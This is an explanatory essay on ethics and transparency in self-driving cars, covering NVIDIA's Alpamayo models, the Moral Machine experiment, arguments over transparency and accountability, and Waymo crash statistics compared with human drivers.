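The entry on reinforcement learning for R1 comes from Manalu and colleagues, who report that the released model learned only by imitation, although *Alpamayo-R1* also describes experiments with reinforcement learning. They treat reinforcement learning as the only difference between R1 and 1.5, but 1.5 also has a new vision-language model and over four times as many written reasons. Comparing the two therefore can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

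NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) explains that navigation guidance lets a user tell the car to turn left in 200 metres. It is unclear how much better Alpamayo 1.5 drives than R1, because NVIDIA has published different results. The model card for 1.5 reports an error of 1.11 metres in difficult scenes, compared with 1.22 metres for R1, an improvement of 9%. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, updated in August 2026, refers to a larger set of test scenes and reports 0.916 metres for 1.5 and still 1.22 metres for R1, an improvement of 25%.

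*LLM Info* also states that the Alpamayo models run in data centres, not in cars. Developers can use them as teachers to train smaller models for the car, which might not write reasons. NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 130 methods in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* and note that some systems learn from written reasoning but drive without producing it, because writing takes time. The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, uses cameras covering all directions and has about three times as many parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

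### What other companies say about their systems

Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Mobileye all use learning, but they describe different ways of organising it. Outsiders can't check the companies' claims against the software.

Waymo's December 2025 post describes learned components that generate paths and a separate layer in the car that checks those paths. The company also says it trains large models first, then uses them to train the smaller ones that run in the car. In his October 2025 post, Elluswamy said Tesla's single network can also produce intermediate results that engineers can inspect, such as a 3D picture of the surroundings.

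Wayve, a British company, says that its AI Driver is an end-to-end model, that it works without high-definition maps, and that carmakers can adapt it to different vehicles and sensors. Mobileye describes a "compound AI system", in which several specialised components share the work and RSS sets limits on what the car may do.

### The Moral Machine

Recordings show how people drive, but not how they think a car should act when someone will be harmed whatever it does. In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website, the Moral Machine, to ask people directly. In each scene, a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and visitors decided whether it should stay on course or swerve, knowing who would die in each case.

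Each session of the Moral Machine experiment had 13 scenes. The scenes varied in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants' strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones.

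The strength of these preferences varied by country. Awad and colleagues found three broad groups of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan and China. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The visitors were not a representative sample of any country. They chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated. A German government ethics commission had decided in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age or sex in an unavoidable accident, so a car that followed the votes would break that rule.

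### Turning votes into a policy

Also in 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using the Moral Machine's data to make decisions. They used 18 million choices by 1.3 million voters to estimate how much weight each voter gave to features such as the number of deaths, then averaged these estimates into one model. In a new dilemma, the machine would use this model to predict which option the voters would choose. People can read the model's weights, unlike those of most driving networks.

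The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 why combining rankings is difficult. Suppose there are at least three options, and a voting rule has to turn any set of individual rankings into one complete, transitive group ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can do this and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
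- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Suppose three equally large groups vote on the car behind the cyclist:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Follow | Cross the line | Squeeze past |
| Impatient but careful | Cross the line | Squeeze past | Follow |
| Impatient but law-abiding | Squeeze past | Follow | Cross the line |

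Two thirds prefer following to crossing, two thirds prefer crossing to squeezing past, and two thirds prefer squeezing past to following, so no option beats both of the others.

The theorem still allows a fair vote in some cases. If people accept the same risk estimates, care only about injury and delay, and differ only in their value for H, nobody ranks crossing last. Majority voting then produces no cycle, and the option preferred by the voter with the middle value of H wins. The cycle above depends on the third group, who object to crossing the line in itself.

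Noothigattu and colleagues' model gives each outcome a score for each voter, rather than only a rank. But averaging these scores treats them as comparable between people, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are not.

### Why dilemmas can mislead

A common objection to the Moral Machine is that real cars rarely face a choice between two certain deaths. The engineer Noah Goodall argued in 2016 that researchers should focus on managing risk rather than on trolley problems, named after a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

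Ranking outcomes that are certain doesn't settle choices between risks. Almost everyone thinks two deaths are worse than one, but this doesn't determine whether a 0.1% chance of two deaths is worse than a 0.3% chance of one, the comparison Thoma's lane change requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method needs people's choices between gambles to make that comparison. Noothigattu and colleagues instead estimate their scores from how often people choose each outcome. If 99% of people would save five lives over one, this shows that they agree, but not how much risk they would accept to save the five. The Moral Machine also had no questions about how much delay people would accept to avoid a small risk, which is the main trade-off in the cyclist example.

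New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018) defends crash dilemmas against the criticism that they are too artificial, and shows that ordinary driving involves the same kind of trade-off. For example, a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway may have a large lorry on one side and a small car on the other. It can stay in the centre of its lane, give the lorry more room or give the small car more room. All three are defensible, but moving away from the lorry shifts some risk to the people in the small car without their knowledge or consent.

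The article also argues that such a choice, even when learned, differs from a human driver's panicked reflex because the company predetermined it by training the network in advance. This argument is more convincing for lane position, which a company can test before the car goes on the road, than for a rare emergency that nobody foresaw.

### What the learned path leaves out

If a learned system crosses the lane line to pass the cyclist, it produces a path but no value for H and no ranking of rules. Alpamayo might also produce a sentence explaining that the car moved left because of a slow cyclist. The annotators' guidelines list possible causes such as road users, signals, lane markings and the route, but not the seconds saved or the size of the risk accepted, so even a faithful sentence in this format would leave out the trade-off between time and risk.

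A tester could still estimate H from the car's behaviour by changing the delay in a simulator. But when the system picks paths at random, the tester would need around 400 runs at each delay to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the car crosses. The tester would also have to repeat the work after retraining, because new recordings can change the trade-off without anyone editing code about cyclists.

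Changing the trade-off is also harder with a learned system. With a hand-written planner, a regulator who thought H was too low could ask the company to raise that one number. With a learned system, the company would have to change the recordings or the reward, retrain the network and test whether the car left cyclists more room. Retraining could also change how the car behaves at junctions or around parked vans, so those situations would need testing again.

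## The case for transparency: finding faults and holding someone to account

Supporters of transparency object to decision procedures that people can't read or inspect, mainly because such procedures make it hard to find and repair faults and to hold anyone to account for the harm that results.

### The argument from safety

1. Testing never reveals every fault in a self-driving car, so some appear only on the road.
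2. Engineers can't be confident that they have fixed a fault unless they know what caused it.
3. A car can do well in tests by relying on cues that are missing or misleading elsewhere.
4. Regulators can't judge a company's case that its car is safe if the company hides the evidence and reasoning behind it.
5. Therefore, engineers and regulators must be able to find out how the car reaches its decisions.

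Knowing what caused a fault helps engineers check whether they have fixed it. Suppose a fleet injures cyclists in 20 out of every 10 million passes, and the company retrains the network to try to get this below 4. If the engineers don't know what went wrong, they can only count injuries again, and they would need about 7.5 million passes without an injury to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4 in 10 million. But if they find from the logs that the software lost track of cyclists when the sun was low behind them, they can replay those scenes and see whether the new version keeps track of the cyclists. They still need other tests to check that retraining hasn't made the car worse in other situations.

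Programs in other fields have also learned misleading cues. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) describes a program for screening job applications that learned to favour people named Jared, presumably because the company that supplied the data once had a star employee of that name. A car might similarly learn to recognise cyclists by their reflective jackets. Suppose it detects 99.9% of cyclists who wear one and 90% of those who don't. In a test city where 95% wear them, it misses about 0.6% of cyclists. In a city where only 40% wear them, it misses about 6%. A tester could discover this by comparing cyclists with and without jackets, but only if they thought to check jackets. Someone who could see which features the network relied on could find the problem without first guessing its cause.

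Much of this argument concerns the company's own engineers, who already have the code and the logs. The main reason to give outsiders access is that regulators need to judge a car before it hurts anyone. Other companies could also avoid a fault if they knew about it. Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, describes the recommendations of a group of 14 experts that included him. They wanted data on crashes and near-crashes to be as open as possible. They also wanted the cars' algorithms to be audited, and safety to improve with each new model or update, not just on average across a company's cars. Regulators would then have something new to judge every time the software changed.

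### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that engineers should build readable models for important decisions from the start. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She thinks explaining such a model afterwards is a poor substitute, because the explanation may not match what the model computes.

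In a 2021 presentation, Rudin gave the example of Glenn Rodriguez. A parole board turned him down because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. If COMPAS were a short table of points for age and past convictions, a prisoner could add up his own points and spot a mistake.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. In a 2020 talk, she claimed that people who understand a model can find its errors and so make it more accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. According to the paper, machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in high-stakes decisions even one error may be too many.

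This advice is much harder to follow in a self-driving car. A parole model can work from a dozen facts that people have already put into words, but a car's cameras produce millions of pixel values, and engineers have no short formula that reliably finds a cyclist in them. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes, but driving involves more than recognising what is in a picture.

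The planner is a better candidate for transparency. A company can use a neural network to find the cyclist and a readable planner, such as a rulebook, to decide whether to pass her. People could then see how the planner balances delay against the risk of injury, though not why the network failed to detect someone. Grant and colleagues cite Rudin for the view that high-stakes decisions should not rely on black boxes, at least where more explainable alternatives exist. A readable planner would be a poor alternative if it injured more people than a learned one.

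### A flight recorder for robots

Other researchers accept that a robot's software may be hard to read, and concentrate on recording what the robot does. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, propose that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. They think investigators will need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident. The recorder is meant to let people see what happened inside the robot, so it is the opposite of a black box in Rudin's sense. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the word "ethical" reflects the project's view that deploying social robots without such a recorder would be irresponsible.

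Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder, which can be a device or software, securely stores sensor data, motor commands and control decisions. While programming one, Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that the concept is very simple because the recorder is a data logger.

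A useful recorder for a car is more complicated. A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 300 in the 30 seconds before a crash, and the one that mattered may be the earliest. If the software is a trained network, a list of these decisions won't show why it made them. Investigators would also want to rerun the software on an altered copy of the recorded sensor data, for example with the glare removed from the camera images, to see whether the car would then brake. They would need the exact version of the software and, for a system like Alpamayo, which starts each path from random numbers, those numbers too. A record of a learned system's decisions is therefore much more useful to people who also have access to the system.

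### The argument from accountability

1. Whether people deserve blame for a harm, and often whether they must pay for it, depends on what they knew, what they could have foreseen and what they chose.
2. After a crash, much of the evidence about this is in the car's data and the company's files.
3. A company whose car injures people owes them reasons.
4. Whoever sets a fleet's trade-off between time and safety imposes risks on everyone on the road, and the public must be able to challenge that kind of power.
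5. Therefore, companies must give investigators and injured people the evidence about a crash, and tell the public how their cars make trade-offs.

The argument for transparency is weakest on compensation, because a compulsory insurance scheme could pay anyone injured by a self-driving car with proof of the crash but no information about the car's decision. However, an injured cyclist would not learn from the payment whether the company had known about the fault and left it in place.

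Decision-makers also may not always owe people reasons. Grant and colleagues point out that US lenders must explain why they refuse credit, but employers have no legal duty, and arguably no moral one, to explain why they reject an applicant. The case for owing an explanation is stronger on the road than in hiring, because the cyclist was injured, while a rejected applicant missed a benefit that the employer was free to give to someone else.

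The public can challenge a trade-off only if someone knows what it is. A company with a hand-written planner can publish its value for H, the exchange rate between delay and injury, but a company with a learned system would first have to estimate that value in a simulator.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Some philosophers worry that even with perfect records there may be nobody to blame. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) discusses Robert Sparrow's version, which concerns autonomous weapons. The programmers can't fully predict or control what the weapon does, the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The result is a responsibility gap. John Danaher adds that people usually want to see someone punished for a harm, so there may also be a "retribution gap".

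Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin propose that all users of self-driving cars share responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance, because every user imposes a similar risk and only luck determines whose car hits someone. Nyholm expects many people would find this insufficient because it leaves nobody to punish.

His own answer is that a self-driving car does not act independently. It pursues goals and follows traffic rules, but people choose its destination, supervise it and can stop it or change how it drives. He compares it to a small child raking leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. If an adult robs a bank with a child's help, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. Similarly, the people who start, supervise and manage a car's driving are responsible for what it does.

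Unpredictability doesn't excuse them either. Nyholm argues that someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine controlled by a random process is responsible for the harm it causes. By the same reasoning, a company that chooses to put a neural network on the road is to blame for the harm the network causes, even if nobody understands how it works. People are therefore still responsible when a system is opaque, but it is harder to prove which of them is at fault.

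Nyholm leaves that question open and suggests what to ask:

- Who was supervising the car?
- Who could have taken over or stopped it?
- Whose preferences shaped its driving style?
- Who was best placed to observe its behaviour?
- Who understood, at least broadly, how it worked?

For an empty robotaxi, the answer to most of these questions is the company. If an owner was supposed to supervise the car, the answers may be different people, and investigators need a record of who was in control at the time.

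Supervision also has to be possible in practice. Santoni de Sio cites a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to regain control after a sudden failure near a curve, and none managed it. The European expert group warned against making such drivers scapegoats by giving them a role they have no real chance to perform. It also warned against the opposite outcome, in which nobody can be blamed for an avoidable crash.

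Better software alone won't prevent either outcome, because the obstacles to an explanation can be legal or organisational. If one company supplied the perception software, another built the car and a third runs the fleet, each may be able to explain only part of what happened. Santoni de Sio therefore wants institutions in which the relevant people are able and willing to answer questions.

In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes a formal analysis to help determine responsibility after a harm. It uses numerical measures of how much an agent influenced an outcome and how intentional its behaviour appears. These measures would need careful interpretation for a car that squeezed past a cyclist, because the car may have chosen the option most likely to injure her only because it saved time.

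### What designers owe to people at risk

Grant and colleagues think disclosure is not enough. A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she admits it. She owes him due consideration, which means she must decide in a way that responds properly to his moral claims. They argue that opaque models often make this duty hard to fulfil, but accept that other reasons can outweigh it.

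One way to treat someone unfairly is to ignore available evidence. In one example, a defendant with a long criminal record gets a high risk score, but his neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. A judge who followed the score would treat him unfairly, even if the scores were accurate on average.

A self-driving car doesn't hear testimony, but it can fail to use a visible clue, such as a cyclist glancing over her shoulder before she moves out. This part of the argument therefore applies to driving, but it doesn't clearly favour readable systems, because an end-to-end network may use such clues better.

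Decision-makers can also fail by using information they should ignore. Amazon abandoned a recruitment program that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". A network trained on human driving could learn to leave some cyclists less room because of their sex or skin colour, if the recorded drivers did so. An inspector might never find this bias by examining the network itself, but she could test for it in a simulator by changing only the cyclist's appearance and measuring how much room the car leaves.

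Grant and colleagues' most ambitious claim would count against readable programs too. They imagine courts replacing jurors with computer models that reach the same verdicts by the same reasoning. They argue that something would still be wrong, because a moral agent should normally make such a decision, and take responsibility for it, as a sign of respect for the defendant.

Emergency braking doesn't fit this model. At 54 km/h, a car travels 7.5 metres in half a second, and in that time a human driver reacts without weighing anyone's moral claims. So a pedestrian doesn't lose careful consideration when software brakes instead of a driver. But designers can consider her claims months earlier, when they decide how much risk the cars may impose. If a company trains a network to copy human driving and never checks what trade-off it has learned, nobody ever considers her claims. For self-driving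 cars, the duty of consideration applies mainly to designers and regulators, who should find out what trade-off a car makes before it goes on the road.

### Planning around the machine

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) makes an argument for transparency that would apply even to an accurate and fair machine. He imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for government jobs better than any person or other program could. Applicants can ask for another review, and the government answers for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers to its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad. She therefore can't plan her life effectively, which undermines her autonomy.

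Vaassen's argument concerns life-changing decisions that people can prepare for. A crash usually leaves no time to prepare, and few people plan their lives around how a car will brake in an emergency. A weaker version of the argument does apply to ordinary traffic, because people need to predict what cars will do. For example, a blind pedestrian might choose her route to work based on whether robotaxis stop for someone waiting at the kerb.

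She doesn't need the code to find this out. Vaassen thinks the useful information is which changes in circumstances reliably change the decision. Testers may be able to discover this by recording a system's inputs and outputs, although he accepts that they can mistake a correlation for a cause.

### The kind of transparency each argument supports

| Argument | Kind of transparency | Who needs it |
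|---|---|---|
| Engineers must trace faults to fix them | Stored record and access to the procedure | Engineers and investigators |
| Regulators must judge whether a car is safe | Design documents and access to the procedure | Regulators |
| Blame depends on what people knew and chose | Stored record, together with company files | Investigators and courts |
| Companies owe reasons to people they injure | Explanation, with a record to check it against | Injured people and their families |
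| Designers owe consideration to people at risk | Access to the procedure, at least for testing | Designers, auditors and regulators |
| People need to plan around the cars | Published design, including typical behaviour | Everyone on the road |
| The public must be able to challenge trade-offs | Published design, including the trade-offs | The public |

None of these arguments requires a company to publish its source code for everyone, which weakens several common objections to transparency.

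### Trade secrets, gaming and overload

Companies can object that transparency would reveal trade secrets. Vaassen worries that people will in practice lose any right to an explanation if they have to show, for every request, that the explanation wouldn't reveal a secret. Independent auditors could inspect the system in confidence instead, but he replies that this wouldn't give the people affected any information they could act on.

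That is a serious loss for GOV-1's applicants, but a smaller one for road users. A regulator can use confidential inspection to decide whether to approve a car. A cyclist mainly wants to know how much room the cars will leave her, which competitors can already measure in the street. If she is injured and her case depends on the code, an independent expert could examine it without publishing it. The objection is therefore strong against publishing code and training data, but weak against inspection or a public description of how the cars behave.

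Another objection is that people will exploit what they learn. If GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, Vaassen suggests, students might join only to improve their chances, and membership would become a less reliable sign of skill. On the road, pedestrians who know that a car always stops could step out in front of it, and drivers could cut in. But they can learn this by watching the cars, so secrecy offers little protection. Publishing the exact patterns that confuse a car's cameras would be more dangerous, because an attacker could print them on a sign. A company can reasonably limit such details to regulators and others who need them to fix the problem.

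People may also use the information to protect themselves, for example by wearing a reflective jacket because the cars detect it better. Yet this shifts the work of avoiding crashes to those with the least protection. The European expert group recommended instead that cars adapt to vulnerable road users. If a company announces that its cars have trouble detecting dark clothing, it should not be able to use that warning to blame a pedestrian who wore a black coat.

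Too much information can be as useless as too little. Vaassen gives the example of telling a rejected applicant that her application activated node 64879508, which in turn activated one node and inhibited another. The explanation may be true, but it doesn't help her. A log of 300 planner decisions wouldn't help an injured cyclist either. She needs a short account in plain words, and an expert who can check it against the log.

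The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has raised a related problem, which Vaassen applies to algorithms. If experts must always give reasons that other people can follow, they may stop relying on good reasons that only they understand. A company might replace a planner that responds to a cyclist's glance with one that always leaves cyclists 1.5 metres, because a fixed rule is easier to defend in public, even if it leads to more injuries. The company would have less reason to switch if it had to justify the original planner to specialists at a regulator, who could follow its more complicated reasoning.

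## The case that tested performance is enough

Some philosophers think good test results would justify using a planner whose choices even specialists can't fully explain. They reject the idea that people must understand how a machine decides before they can rely on it, though they don't object to companies publishing their test results.

### Whether people are any more transparent

John Zerilli and three colleagues argue for this view in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?*, which the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published in 2018. One of their targets was a committee of the UK House of Lords. It considered AI systems that could substantially affect someone's life unacceptable unless they could fully explain their decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks. The reply runs as follows:

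1. People can't observe the processes in their brains that produce their decisions, and they often make up reasons afterwards.
2. Society still accepts human decisions if the person can give ordinary reasons, such as which factors counted most.
3. The transparency that society requires should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
4. Therefore, a machine that can give ordinary reasons is transparent enough, even if nobody can follow its internal workings.

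Zerilli and colleagues apply the first premise even to judges. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of which witnesses to believe. Having to justify a decision to a group doesn't guarantee good reasons either. In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even one that added no information, such as needing to make copies.

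Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to an explanation. An insurer's program might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. A car could similarly report that it would have passed the cyclist if the oncoming lane had been clear for two more seconds.

Jonathan Adkins makes a similar complaint about cars. He heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety officials in the US. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people expect self-driving cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths a year.

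The comparison with human drivers is a good argument against requiring that people be able to follow every step inside a network, since no driver could meet that standard. But a driving examiner can learn a lot from a short test because learners see and think much as the examiner does. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will almost certainly stop for one in a grey coat, but a network that passed the same test might not.

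The third premise also supports stricter requirements for a fleet than for a driver. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 650,000 miles, while Waymo's cars had driven more than 400 times as far by June 2026. A related worry is that nobody can punish a machine. Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines don't need incentives to behave well. However, the companies that build them do need such incentives.

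They also accept that regulators could hold machines to a higher standard where machines can do much better than people, but they know of nobody who makes that argument about transparency. A car can do better in one respect, because engineers can rerun its software on the sensor data it recorded before a crash, while a driver can't replay what she saw. It is reasonable to ask a company for that data even though no driver could provide a similar record.

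### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises people's moods. Doctors rely on such drugs because there is good evidence that they work. London concludes that when people understand causes poorly, proof that a system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its results. Insisting on a system that doctors can explain may harm patients if that system makes more mistakes.

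A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

London wants developers to test a system for a specific task, and doctors to use it only for that task. A well-known case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows why. A program trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Researchers noticed the problem in a readable model and suspected that a more accurate neural network had learned the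 same pattern. The case supports transparency, but it also supports London's restriction, since nobody had tested the program on patients whose treatment depended on it.

Drugs are an imperfect analogy for self-driving cars. Unlike a drug, which stays the same after its trial, a car can get new software every few weeks. Nobody assigns trips at random to robotaxis and human drivers, as researchers assign patients to a drug or a placebo. Cyclists can't refuse to share the road with self-driving cars the way patients can usually refuse a treatment. Even when nobody can explain how a drug works, its maker has to disclose trial data and side effects to regulators.

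### The cost of waiting

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to more deaths. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and 1.34 people died for every 100 million miles in 2022. If self-driving cars could take over a tenth of those miles and halve the death rate on them, each year of delay would mean about 2,100 more deaths.

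Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In early 2026, when its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, taking the cars off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes if people drove the same miles instead.

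However, the argument applies only to requirements that cause a delay. Fitting a recorder to a car, or letting a regulator inspect the software in confidence, needn't delay a fleet for long. Replacing a learned planner with a readable one could take years, and the new planner might drive worse.

A serious failure can also delay safer cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that two notorious crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Cruise robotaxi, were enough to shut down those companies' driverless programmes. If transparency helps a company find the faults behind such crashes earlier, it may bring safer cars to the road sooner, which is the benefit the argument is meant to protect.

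### How many miles it takes

The argument from performance also needs evidence that the cars are safer. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to provide that evidence, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting through n miles without a death if

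e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that it does no worse than the 2022 human rate of 1.34 would take only about 224 million miles without a death, because a higher rate is easier to match.

Each death raises the distance needed to support the same claim:

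| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would have a 45% chance of failing the test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. If its death rate were only 20% below, the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles, which would take 24 years at 4 million miles a week, to have a 50% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers.

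Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in three fatal collisions by late August, none of them considered the company's fault. In the first two, human drivers ran into an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, in Dallas in August, an SUV hit a pedestrian, who then collided with a Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that the police said the Waymo hit him, while the company said he struck the car's left rear.

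Excluding these deaths because other people were at fault would be misleading unless the human figures excluded such deaths too. A fairer comparison counts every Waymo and every human-driven vehicle involved in a fatal crash, whoever was at fault. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June, rather than two. If they were no safer than human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. That is encouraging but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

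### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Because deaths are rare, researchers mostly compare less serious crashes. Waymo's own researchers publish most of these comparisons. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company covered 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The company has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

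| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human figures. The reduction varied by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected. They were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected.

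The researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out motorways. Then they gave more weight to areas where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile.

The police never hear about many crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones to federal regulators. Waymo's researchers therefore increased the injury crash figures for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. With this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 82%, and without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

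A simpler mistake, confusing crashes with crashed vehicles, would distort the comparison more. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the right human figure is 3.3, and using 1.9 would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted, and cars without modern safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed part of this problem by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims involving Waymo were 92% less frequent than those for drivers in general and 90% less frequent than those for people driving recent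 models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. It is harder to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

### Independent checks

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, but they judged the crashes themselves. They took 1,692 records from all companies, drawn from reports to federal regulators from July 2021 to December 2024, and reduced them to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

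The study found 64 possibly reportable crashes by driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Weighting the human rate by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of about 67%.

The results differed by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two crashes. The study is a preprint, so it has not yet passed peer review.

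IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although the two used very different benchmarks. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. IIHS didn't correct for unreported crashes, and it averaged over the whole urban area instead of concentrating on the streets where Waymo drives. Such choices can considerably change the result for a single city, but only a large error would eliminate the overall difference between Waymo and human drivers.

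IIHS relied on crash descriptions written by the companies, which may have introduced errors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes by all driverless operators. Among crashes where the company had named a police agency elsewhere in its report, 46% seemed too minor to report because the description left out the police. IIHS may therefore have missed some of Waymo's reportable crashes, but it would have to have missed more than two thirds of them to erase the difference from human drivers.

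Another complication is that almost half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang compared driverless and human-driven vehicles in fairly serious crashes and found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with people in them, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. They don't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

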